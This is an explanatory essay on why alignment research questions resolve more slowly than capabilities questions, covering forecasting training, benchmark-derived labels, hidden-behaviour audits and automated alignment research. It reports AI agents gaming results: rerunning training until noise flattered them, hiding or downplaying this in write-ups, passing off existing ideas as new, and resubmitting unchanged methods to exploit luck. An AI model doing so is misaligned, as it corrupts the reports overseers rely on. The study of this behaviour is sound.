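# Which alignment research questions get answered in time, and why capabilities research has more of them

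## What it takes for a research question to be resolved

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems perform tasks better, faster or more cheaply. Researchers try new training methods, model designs and data sources, and they usually judge the result on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A typical question is whether a new training method gives a model a higher score on a set of programming problems than the old method does with the same computing power. To answer it, someone trains a model each way, runs both on the problems and compares the scores.

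Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to find out whether they do. It includes training methods meant to discourage deception, tests for dangerous behaviour, and attempts to infer a model's knowledge or goals from its internal activity. A typical question is whether a model that behaves well in tests would still behave well if it had a real opportunity to do harm and expected nobody to notice. Further tests provide limited evidence, because a model that can distinguish tests from real use could pass them all and still do harm outside them. Alignment and capabilities research overlap, since a method that makes models follow instructions more faithfully also makes them more useful, but their central questions differ in how easily they can be settled.

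### Conditions for a resolvable question

A question is resolvable if someone has fixed its wording in advance, all sides accept the procedure that will settle it, and the answer comes soon enough to inform the decision it bears on or the next round of training. Much of the vocabulary comes from forecasting, where people attach probabilities to future events and check them later. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the date someone asks a question from the resolution date, when the outcome becomes known. The time between making a prediction and learning the answer is the resolution lag. The recorded answer is an outcome label, and anyone can score the prediction against it.

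Poor wording makes questions unresolvable more often than one would expect. Lee and colleagues give "Will COVID vaccines effectively prevent COVID?" as an example of an ambiguous question. Two people could agree on every infection figure and still disagree about the answer. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents draft 14,073 rough questions from news articles and company forecasts, then had other agents add exact criteria to each one. Checks for quality, ambiguity and resolvability, along with the removal of duplicates, left 1,499. When an expert forecaster resolved 100 of these by hand, three still had no valid answer. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one, and the permitted sources did not publish the required figure for the other two. Bosse and colleagues estimate that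 about 4% of their questions need voiding, compared with roughly 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions.

The procedure for resolving a question must also handle missing and conflicting evidence. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses a language model to resolve its forecasting questions from news reports, instructs the model to leave a question unresolved if the criteria are unclear, the data are missing, the evidence is only indirect, or reports conflict and nothing reconciles them. Negative answers are particularly hard to establish. The agents that Bosse and colleagues used did worst on obscure events that might not have happened, because news outlets don't report, for example, that a ministry did not issue a tender. Research has the same problem, because a lack of published evidence for an effect does not show that the effect doesn't exist.

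How soon an answer must arrive to be useful depends on who needs it. A company that decides in March whether to release a model can't base that decision on an answer, however rigorous, that arrives in June.

### Rewriting "does interpretability work?"

Interpretability is the part of alignment research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. People in the field argue about whether it works, but that question has no answer as stated, because "works" could mean gaining scientific understanding, catching a deceptive model, or repairing a faulty one.

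Adding a date and some detail to a research question helps, but it is not always enough to resolve it. In a market on the prediction site Manifold, *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern*, traders bet on whether anyone will have found something inside a large language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. The description runs to several paragraphs and excludes specific cases, such as finding where a model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower. But the answer depends on the personal judgement of the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, so people who distrust his judgement have no reason to accept the result. The market stood at 26% in May 2026, which reflects traders' expectations about both what interpretability researchers will find and what Yudkowsky will accept.

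It is better to pick one job for interpretability and find a case where the right answer is already known. One such job is helping an investigator discover behaviour that a model conceals. *AuditBench* (2026) trained one of 14 hidden behaviours into each of 56 models, so the right answers are known. It also built an AI investigator that questions a model over several turns and then guesses the hidden behaviour. Researchers can give the investigator different tools, some limited to prompting and others that look inside the model, and measure how much each one helps.

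The question might then become: "In ten runs on each of the 56 AuditBench models, completed by 31 March 2027, will the published investigator name the hidden behaviour at least ten percentage points more often with interpretability tool T and the prompting tools than with the prompting tools alone?" The full wording would name the tool and the language model the investigator uses, and the question would be void if the runs failed. Sceptics and enthusiasts could both agree to these terms beforehand.

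This test leaves out much of the original question. The developers planted these behaviours on purpose, and behaviour that arises by accident in ordinary training may look different inside the model. Even within the benchmark, the planting method matters. Models that acquired their behaviour from synthetic documents were the easiest to audit, and most tools, including interpretability tools, helped with them. The ten-point threshold is arbitrary. A "no" could mean that the tool is useless or that this investigator uses it badly. A tool that finds a behaviour known to be present might still be unable to show that a model has no hidden behaviours, which is what a developer would most like to know before release.

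Forecasting researchers describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, observe that questions that resolve quickly are of debatable relevance to long-run dangers, while rigorous answers to the most relevant questions may take decades. One of their remedies is to ask a cluster of short-run questions that each relate to the long-run concern in a different way and are only weakly correlated with each other. For interpretability, a cluster could include questions about predicting a model's mistakes or removing a dangerous skill. This narrows the gap between the questions people can settle and the one they care about, but someone still has to judge how large the remaining gap is.

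### From an answer to a training signal

Once a question has an answer, that answer can be used to correct whoever made a prediction, including a language model. The model reads the question and gives a probability *p* that the answer is yes. The answer is later recorded as *o* = 1 for yes or *o* = 0 for no. The usual measure of the prediction's error is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where lower is better.

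| Forecast | Score if the answer is yes | Score if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.8 | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| *p* = 0.5 | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |

A forecast of 0.5 receives a penalty of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. A forecast of 0.8 receives a smaller penalty if the event happens and a much larger one if it doesn't, so it is the better forecast only if the event is likely enough. If the event's true probability is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected penalty of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term is the same for every forecast, and the first is zero only when *p* = *q*, so a forecaster does best by reporting the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. If *q* is 0.8, the forecast of 0.8 has an expected penalty of 0.16 and does better than 0.5. If *q* is only 0.6, its expected penalty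 is 0.28 and it does worse than 0.5.

To train a model this way, developers use reinforcement learning and flip the sign of the error, so that a smaller error earns a larger reward. In a common version, the model attempts the same question several times, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the attempts with above-average reward more likely. If one attempt says 0.8, another says 0.5 and the answer turns out to be yes, the algorithm favours the 0.8, even if 0.5 was the more sensible estimate on the evidence. This kind of training needs many questions with known answers, because a single outcome is a very noisy measure of a forecast's quality and gives little guidance on what to change. As Bosse and colleagues point out, it takes outcomes on many questions to tell a well-calibrated forecast of 70% from a poorly calibrated 60%. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*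 (2026), a survey, notes that a yes-or-no resolution is authoritative but reveals little about which search or step of reasoning helped.

### Training on world events

World events supply many answers, and training a model on them improves its forecasts. In an early result, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where traders bet money on events, plus 100,000 machine-generated questions. The model saw each question once, in date order, because on a second pass it would have learned the outcomes. On 1,265 later questions, the trained model, with seven forecasts combined, had a Brier score of 0.190 (lower is better), against 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, a much larger system. Polymarket's own prices were still well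 ahead, at 0.151.

That model worked from headlines the researchers had collected, and its training questions had already resolved. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let the model search the web itself and trained it on events that had not yet happened. Each evening at 20:00 the system issues questions about the following day. It keeps 500 of the roughly 2,047 candidates that pass the quality filters on average, and the model makes four attempts at each, with at least one web search per attempt. At 20:30 the next day the system collects the answers, attaches a reward of −(*p* − *o*)² to each stored attempt and updates the model. Over eight days of training, three small open models generally improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration (how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies) on a common set of 500 test questions. The researchers did not block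 betting sites, so some of the gain could come from learning to look up the odds. The system also had to discard an average of 35.65% of the questions because their answers were not available at collection time, even though the events were chosen to resolve within a day.

Two papers from October 2026 use past events instead of a live stream. The events resolved after the base model's release, so the model cannot have memorised the outcomes, and its searches are limited to material published before each forecast date. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on 2,113 Polymarket questions with the market prices hidden. On 265 test questions it had a Brier score of 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256. Both did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5, which would have scored 0.25, and the crowd, which scored 0.189. The questions were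 deliberately hard, as the researchers kept only those on which the market was still between 10% and 90%. The model improved more clearly in calibration and search efficiency. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and its searches per attempt fell from 3.8 to 2.25 as it stopped repeating fruitless queries.

In *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent forecasts the same event on several dates before it resolves, and each forecast is scored against the outcome. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. On Forecast-Dojo, a test set of 230 later events, training raised accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5% and lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. These Brier scores look much worse than the others only because they add up the squared errors over all the possible outcomes of a question; on this scale, spreading the probability evenly scored 0.771. Training on a single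 date per event reached 0.668, so the extra dates account for about 40% of the gain. When the researchers swapped the articles that the trained and untrained agents had found, better articles improved the score by 0.011 to 0.016, while better use of the same articles improved it by about 0.06, so the agent had mostly learned how far to trust what it read.

AI forecasters in general are now about as good as the best people on questions of this type. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems had probably matched people chosen for their forecasting record. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. Alexander (2026) notes in *The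 AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody has established how the skill declines on less conventional questions, such as what would follow if some other event happened first. Research questions often take that form, since they ask what would happen if someone trained a model differently.

### Four ways a question can stand

Some questions are already answered in the literature. For example, a reader can look up in minutes whether training on outcomes lowered the Brier score of a particular 14-billion-parameter model. Such an answer can still serve as an outcome label for a model whose knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends) falls before the answer was published, and datasets of machine-learning results use such labels.

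Other questions are open, but an experiment could answer them now. For example, Afifi and colleagues allowed their agent three web searches per question. They have released their questions and software, so anyone with the computing power could test whether the training still helps when the agent gets only one search per question. Such experiments take money and labour, and more of both usually brings the answer sooner.

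A third group of questions can be resolved only by waiting. Karger and colleagues, for example, discuss a scenario in which rapid advances in AI cause major dislocations in white-collar labour markets by 2040. Researchers can't find out today whether this will happen, however much money they spend, and a lag of years also gives forecasters few chances to learn from their mistakes.

The remaining questions can't be tested safely. The question of whether a particular engineered pathogen would cause a pandemic is clear, and releasing the pathogen would answer it, but it could also start one. Waiting doesn't help either, because we would learn that the answer is yes only when the disaster that the forecast was meant to help prevent had happened.

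## How benchmarks supply capabilities research with answers

Many capabilities papers contain a table of benchmark scores. Anyone can turn such a table into questions about which of two methods scored higher on a benchmark, and put them to a model that hasn't seen the table. The researchers have already run the experiments, so the only work left is to extract the answers.

### From a leaderboard to thousands of questions

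For *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 questions of this kind from leaderboards, public tables that rank methods by benchmark score. They copied the leaderboards from Papers with Code, a website that linked machine-learning papers to their results, shortly before it shut down. They started with 1,918 leaderboards in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text.

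Each entry had to be matched to the paper that introduced the method, which is sometimes not the paper that reported the score. A language model traced the original through the citations, and two experts checked the cases where the model's answer was uncertain. A language model then wrote a description of each method, leaving out its results, any comparison with rival methods, and identifying details such as authors, model names and dates. A description that mentioned a method's record score, for example, would give away the answer. Each leaderboard also got a short statement of its goal. A finished question might give the goal of detecting cyberattacks in heavy network traffic with few false alarms, describe two detection methods, and ask which one did better.

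Leaderboards use different scales, so Mule and colleagues rescaled each metric to give the worst entry 0 and the best 1, reversing the scale where a lower score is better. On a leaderboard that runs from 60% to 80%, a method with 75% gets (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75. Where a leaderboard had several metrics, as about 15% did, they took an average. They then paired the entries and recorded the one with the higher rescaled score as the winner. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by roughly one, two or three standard deviations of the scores on that leaderboard. The lowest band starts at 0.8 standard deviations, and this excludes pairs with close scores. The pairs came from 724 leaderboards, with about 16 from each on average.

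Pairing leaderboard entries produces labels much faster than it produces evidence. A leaderboard with *n* entries gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 entries give 190 pairs, but all 190 answers follow from only 20 results. If method A beat method B, and B beat method C, then A beat C, so the 19 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking determine the other 171. One wrong score can produce a wrong answer in as many as 19 pairs. The 190 pairs are therefore worth far less than 190 separate experiments, and a margin of error that treats them as independent will be too narrow.

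Holding some data back for testing also reduces the number of pairs. To keep test methods out of training, Mule and colleagues split the methods into a training group (about 80%) and a test group (about 20%), and formed pairs only within each group. On a leaderboard with 20 entries, the 16 training methods give 120 pairs and the four test methods give six. This leaves out the other 64 possible pairs, which combine a training method with a test method. The leaderboards together produced 10,619 training pairs and 869 test pairs.

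### What a model learns from the pairs

Mule and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to read a goal and two descriptions and name the winner. Language models that compare two items often favour whichever comes first, so the researchers asked every test question twice, once in each order, and counted a pair as correct only if the model was right both times. They made a second test set from 46 leaderboards in other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules.

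| Model | Language-processing test (869 pairs) | Other fields (705 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before this training, answering directly | 20.14% | 3.55% |
| Qwen3-8B before this training, reasoning first | 25.31% | 12.62% |
| Llama 3.1-8B before this training, answering directly | 30.03% | 3.83% |
| GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting tested | 61.10% | 45.96% |
| Qwen3-8B trained to name the winner | 77.10% | 45.67% |
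| Qwen3-8B trained to explain and then name the winner | 71.35% | 49.08% |

The paper reports that Qwen3-8B started at 20% accuracy, or 25% when it reasoned before answering. Neither score means that the model was worse than a coin, because a pair counts as correct only if the model picks the right idea in both orders. A model that guesses afresh each time scores 25%, one that always picks the first idea scores zero, and one that guesses once and sticks to its guess scores 50%. Some of the improvement from training therefore came from learning to give the same answer in both orders, which the trained models did for more than 85% of pairs. But consistent guessing would reach only 50%, and Qwen3-8B reached 77%, so it also learned something about which language-processing methods work.

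In other fields, the scores drop to between 46% and 49%, which is no better than consistent guessing, although they match or slightly exceed GPT-5's. The change of field may not explain the whole drop, because this test set included close calls and used only papers from 2024 onwards. The main test set had methods from the same years as the training set, and Qwen3-8B may have been trained on some of those papers before Mule and colleagues began their work.

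They also found that a model can learn to pick winners without learning to give good reasons. They trained some versions by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +3 for the right choice and −3 for the wrong one, plus a small reward for formatting the reasoning correctly. One version stopped reasoning partway through training but still received the format reward. Another, in the last row of the table, increasingly gave superficial justifications, such as that one idea was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates.

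### Comparisons within a single paper

An earlier dataset avoids some of these problems. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) paired methods from AI conference papers. They compared two methods only if the same paper had tested both, since separate papers may prepare data or choose settings differently. The winner was the method that did better on most of at least three benchmarks. Each test pair included at least one method published after 1 June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of GPT-4.1, the model they trained. The dataset has 6,000 training pairs and 1,585 test pairs.

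Their system combined the trained model with a search tool that found and summarised older papers. It reached 77% on the full test set, again counting only answers that were right in both orders. Without the training, the same system scored about 52%. Training helped GPT-3.5 much less. The score of that model, which was weaker and had an earlier cutoff, rose from 45.0% to 53.7%. Mule and colleagues later tried their own small models on test pairs from this project without further training, and the best reached 67.5%.

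Wen and colleagues also compared their system with 25 researchers, assigning five to each of five topics and asking them to predict the winners of 45 pairs. Each prediction took about nine minutes. The researchers' majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Selecting the best person on each topic with hindsight raised the human score only to 60.0%. A lead of seven pairs is weak evidence that the system predicts better than experts. The human result is still striking, because most of the researchers had published on the topic in question and their majority vote did no better than chance.

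One of the five topics was alignment, and the paper's main example compares the success rates of two jailbreaking methods, which are ways of prompting a model to ignore its safety training. The procedure therefore works just as well for alignment research when the question is which of two methods scores higher. But at the first step, Wen and colleagues used a language model to discard papers that were not empirical, such as those about "rethinking" or "understanding" a topic. Such papers often have no winning method to record. Much of alignment research is about understanding why models behave as they do, so a dataset made this way will contain little of that work.

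### Running new experiments

Three studies from October 2026 used new experiments, so no model could have read the results beforehand. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,653 records, each describing a starting setup, a change to it, and the gain or loss that followed. The changes range from adjusting the learning rate to redesigning part of the model. Producing the records took 171,862 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 65 hours per record.

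The researchers put some of these records into the prompt of Claude Opus 5, rather than training a model on them, and asked it to predict the effect of changes it had not seen. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the actual order exactly and 0 if the two are unrelated. Averaged over five setups, the rank correlation was 0.506 without past records and 0.774 with records from the same setup. Records from other setups also helped, raising the average from 0.628 to 0.729 in a separate test on five small language models.

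Better predictions led to better choices of experiment. When the model had to pick three of 16 candidate changes, records from the same setup reduced the gain lost from missing the best one by 58% on average. In simulated research projects of eight rounds, starting with such records raised the best gain found by 15.8%. Among 13 language models tested in one setup, the worst with records (0.64) ranked the changes better than the best without them (0.62). A field that gets many quick answers therefore has a second advantage, because each answer makes the next experiment easier to choose.

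Past answers can mislead when the circumstances differ. One proposed change involved Muon, a recent algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Similar changes had mostly helped in other setups, so a simple statistical method that copies their results predicted an improvement. But this setup already used Muon, and the change made the model worse. Claude Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly without any records of past changes.

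Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested how well models predict results on a new task without such records. Three language models proposed 288 changes to working solutions for eight old contests from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. To get enough failures, the researchers asked for half of the changes to make the score worse while looking reasonable. They then gave five models the existing code, its score and the proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score. They analysed 269 changes, leaving out 19 for which a run failed or a model gave no usable prediction.

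The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the outcomes (*R*² = 0.49). Under a simple statistical model, always choosing its top-ranked idea would capture √0.49, or 70%, of the gain from the best idea available. *R*² varied widely by task. It was 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. All five models underestimated large changes, and there were some outcomes that none of them predicted. GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold increase in a penalty that keeps a dog-breed classifier's parameters small, but predicted that this would lower the score. Opus 5.5 also predicted a fall, of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by one standard deviation.

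Some of the error in predictions like these is unavoidable. Training a model involves random numbers, for example to set its initial parameters, so a different random seed (the number that determines which random numbers are generated) produces a slightly different model. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much this matters. Its benchmark tests how well an AI system designs a series of experiments, and 1,173 of those experiments served as prediction questions. A model saw the earlier experiments in a series, with their scores, and predicted the next score. The paper expressed the error as a fraction of the typical change from one score to the next.

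They then repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each with fresh seeds. From the spread of the results, they calculated that a forecaster who knew the true average score of every experiment would still have an error of 0.211. Using the previous score as the forecast gives an error of 0.608, and current models' errors are about halfway between the two. The lowest achievable error is probably somewhat higher than 0.211, because the estimate leaves out differences in how a programmer might carry out the same instructions.

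### What the labels leave out

Random variation affects the labels as well as the predictions. If two methods are nearly equal, the winner in a single run of each might change with another seed. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once. Many of the ideas changed the score by less than a quarter of a standard deviation, and for these even the direction of the change may have been due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn observed that the strongest human researchers measured this variation in their first experiment and then ignored any smaller improvement. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

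Extracting results from papers adds errors. When Mule and colleagues checked the descriptions in their test set against the original papers, about 4% were incomplete and 8% were wrong, in some cases because the language model had invented part of the method. Wen and colleagues paid students to correct their test set, with a bonus for catching each other's mistakes, and the share of labels the checkers found to be wrong fell from 11% to 2.5% over four rounds. The most common mistake was misreading whether a higher or lower score was better. For example, a high attack success rate is good in a paper about attacks but bad in a paper about defences. Neither team checked its training pairs by hand, so similar errors probably remain there.

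Published results are also a biased sample, because researchers tend to publish methods that worked. A model trained on papers therefore has few examples of the failures that make up much of ordinary research. When a paper compares its own new method with older ones, picking the new one may be a good way to predict the winner but a poor way to decide what to try. Wen and colleagues found that their system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won, but most of the models that Mule and colleagues trained favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. On a small set of 35 unpublished ideas, Wen and colleagues' system was 63.6% accurate, compared with 77% on published ones. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping records of experiments that brought no improvement, since these can guide later research. A company that saves all its internal results will have a more representative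 set of answers than anyone working from the literature.

The new experiments avoid this bias, but their models are small. In the records that Wang and colleagues collected, the models trained from scratch have between 100 and 190 million parameters, and the largest model of any kind has about seven billion. Bansal and colleagues stopped every run after 15 minutes. Each TasteVal run used a single H100, which Jaffe and Sherburn say is far below the scale of leading AI development. Developers mostly want to know what will improve their largest models, and a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one or even harm it. The only conclusive test is to train the large model, and few organisations can afford to do that often.

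A benchmark score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about, so even an accurate score may not show how useful a model is. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on average. It gives several reasons why benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work, including that they favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models for the test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a follow-up with six newer models, found that none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

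Research becomes harder without a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four of their tasks so that the AI system did not know how they would score its work. They rate a system by its compute efficiency, where 1 means it needs as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5's rating fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, but it is what we would expect if much of the models' success depends on frequent, reliable scores.

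### Slow questions in capabilities research

Capabilities research also has questions that benchmarks can't settle quickly, such as whether AI systems can invent a useful new training method without human help. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI ran. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access, and asked each model for a new method that would beat a strong existing one. They could then compare the gain with that from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They chose this method because neither model had seen the paper that introduced it.

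GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for how much Sol's method slowed training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made their methods look better, and Fable 5 noted during its work that it was doing this in the hope of better results. Fable 5 mentioned the extra runs only briefly in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both models also presented existing ideas as new. The researchers had to read the models' reasoning and examine their methods to find out what was new and what had worked.

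Tests of this kind quickly go out of date. Before Epoch AI had finished writing up the results, developers released newer models whose training data probably included the paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method without acknowledging it, though its result still fell short of the original. Repeating the test requires another recent invention that isn't in the models' training data, and each invention supplies only one test question.

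High scores are also little evidence of an ability to invent new techniques, since people and models can evidently do well on these tasks by adapting and combining known ones. On TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best human experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. But when Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, it found none with a component missing from the existing literature, and none in about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts' submissions contained none either.

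Open-ended research takes longer still to judge, because someone has to decide what would count as a good answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data a model receives no longer resembles its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and additional computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as if reviewing them for a conference.

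The agents did all the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments, but both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents gave up ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. In the project on changing data, the agent tried six statistics based on the model's internal activity, found that none helped, and wrote as if nothing inside the model would. The authors who graded the papers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches, although their objections were specific. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

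Ordinary peer review would have been faster to arrange but much less reliable. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Kirgis and colleagues got more careful verdicts by asking people who had spent months on each question, but grading took these experts days, and the team could study only two papers. Mule and colleagues got thousands of answers from results that already existed.

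Developers could train models on open-ended research if they had an automatic reviewer as trustworthy as a benchmark score. Kirgis and colleagues had each agent send its drafts to an AI reviewer based on the same model, and the reviewer never recommended acceptance over about 15 rounds of revision. Its verdicts matched the human ones, and it raised many of the same objections. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. Testing whether the reviewer can distinguish good papers from bad ones would require both kinds, with a careful expert verdict on each.

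## Alignment techniques scored on benchmarks and retested on larger models

Alignment research has benchmarks too. Researchers know how to define and provoke many kinds of misbehaviour, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong or helping with a disguised harmful request. They can determine whether a training method reduces one of these as easily as whether it improves programming scores.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise and test hundreds of such methods. They chose ten failures, including deception (lying under pressure), sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants). For each failure, they picked an open model of two to seven billion parameters with plenty of room to improve, and three to five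 benchmarks that measure the failure by provoking it in different ways. The jailbreak benchmarks, for example, disguise harmful requests with an added string of text, a role-play persona or a change of wording, so a method that works against only one disguise scores poorly.

### An answer in about an hour

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure. An agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one H200 chip to train the target model. A separate program scored the model on benchmarks that had to finish within roughly another 30 minutes, so the resolution lag was about an hour. The agents could see one another's results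 and kept going for 48 hours or until the scores stopped improving. They proposed 1,601 methods in all.

An agent can raise a benchmark score in ways that nobody wants, so Chen and colleagues added further tests. For each failure, they kept one benchmark hidden, in files that only the scoring program could open, to test the same failure in new circumstances. In prompt injection, for example, a model obeys instructions that someone has planted in the material it is reading, and only the hidden benchmark for this failure had the model use software tools. They also tested general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, and a method failed if the trained model did clearly worse than the original on any of the three.

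The last test was an open-ended audit with a tool called Petri. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new scenarios, talked to the model for one, three or five turns, and rated the model's worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The audit was an independent check because the agents received no audit scores in the main experiments and Chen and colleagues did not use it to choose between methods.

### The share of the gap that a method closes

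The untrained models start from different scores on different benchmarks, so Chen and colleagues measure each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieves. If the untrained model scores *b*, the trained model scores *s* and a perfect score is 1, this share is (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). A model that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 has achieved 0.4/0.5, or 80%, of the possible improvement. The share is zero if the score doesn't change and negative if it falls.

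The overall score for a failure is the geometric mean of these shares. With three benchmarks, that is the cube root of the three shares' product. If any share is zero or negative, the score is zero. In this invented example, methods A and B do equally well on two benchmarks, but B has no effect on the third.

| | Untrained score | Score with A | Gap closed by A | Score with B | Gap closed by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
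| Benchmark 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 80% | 0.9 | 80% |
| Benchmark 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 50% | 0.8 | 50% |
| Benchmark 3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 50% | 0.4 | 0% |
| Ordinary average | | | 60% | | 43% |
| Geometric mean | | | 58% | | 0% |

An ordinary average would give B 43%, even though it may have learned only to handle two particular tests. The geometric mean gives it 0%, so an agent has to improve on every benchmark to make progress. However, the score is very sensitive near zero. If the third benchmark has 200 questions and B gets one more right, its score there rises from 0.4 to 0.405, which closes 0.8% of the gap, but its total jumps from 0% to 15%. A low total above zero is therefore weak evidence that a method works.

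### Results, and a comparison with 28 researchers

The agents made progress on all ten failures. The table lists the best result for each and the larger model on which Chen and colleagues later retested a leading method. The numbers in the model names are parameter counts in billions.

| Failure | Model trained | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen 2B | 96% | Qwen 4B |
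| Deception | Gemma 2B | 82% | Gemma 9B |
| Prompt injection | Qwen 2B | 79% | Qwen 4B |
| Jailbreaks | Phi 3.8B | 67% | Olmo 7B |
| Social bias | Olmo 7B | 60% | Phi 14B |
| Privacy violation | Phi 3.8B | 57% | Phi 14B |
| Power seeking | Llama 3B | 41% | Phi 14B |
| Hallucination | Llama 3B | 40% | Llama 8B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo 7B | 39% | Phi 14B |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 2B | 26% | Qwen 4B |

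For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. In the audits, the methods Chen and colleagues selected made the models safer for almost every failure and conversation length.

Alongside these gains, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases. In five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points, which a developer would probably not accept in a product. The capability check mostly missed these losses because it used only 200 to 300 questions per subject, so a score had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 percentage points before a method failed.

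Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, which the agents overtook after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

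Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers were at a large disadvantage. The agents got a score after every attempt and could try again, while the researchers submitted a written proposal they could not revise. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen one disappointing test run might well have fixed the problem.

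The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores per failure, which biases it upwards. If 150 methods were equally good and chance gave their scores a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points above the true value. On jailbreaks the agents led by 67% to 10%, which is far too much for luck to explain, but on sycophancy they led by only 26% to 12%.

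A few agents tried to exploit this luck by resubmitting an unchanged method. Chen and colleagues found cheating in the work on 39 of the 1,601 methods, and 26 of these cases were resubmissions of this kind. One resubmission reached the top three for its failure, but none of the methods that the paper reports as winners came from cheating.

### Does it hold at scale?

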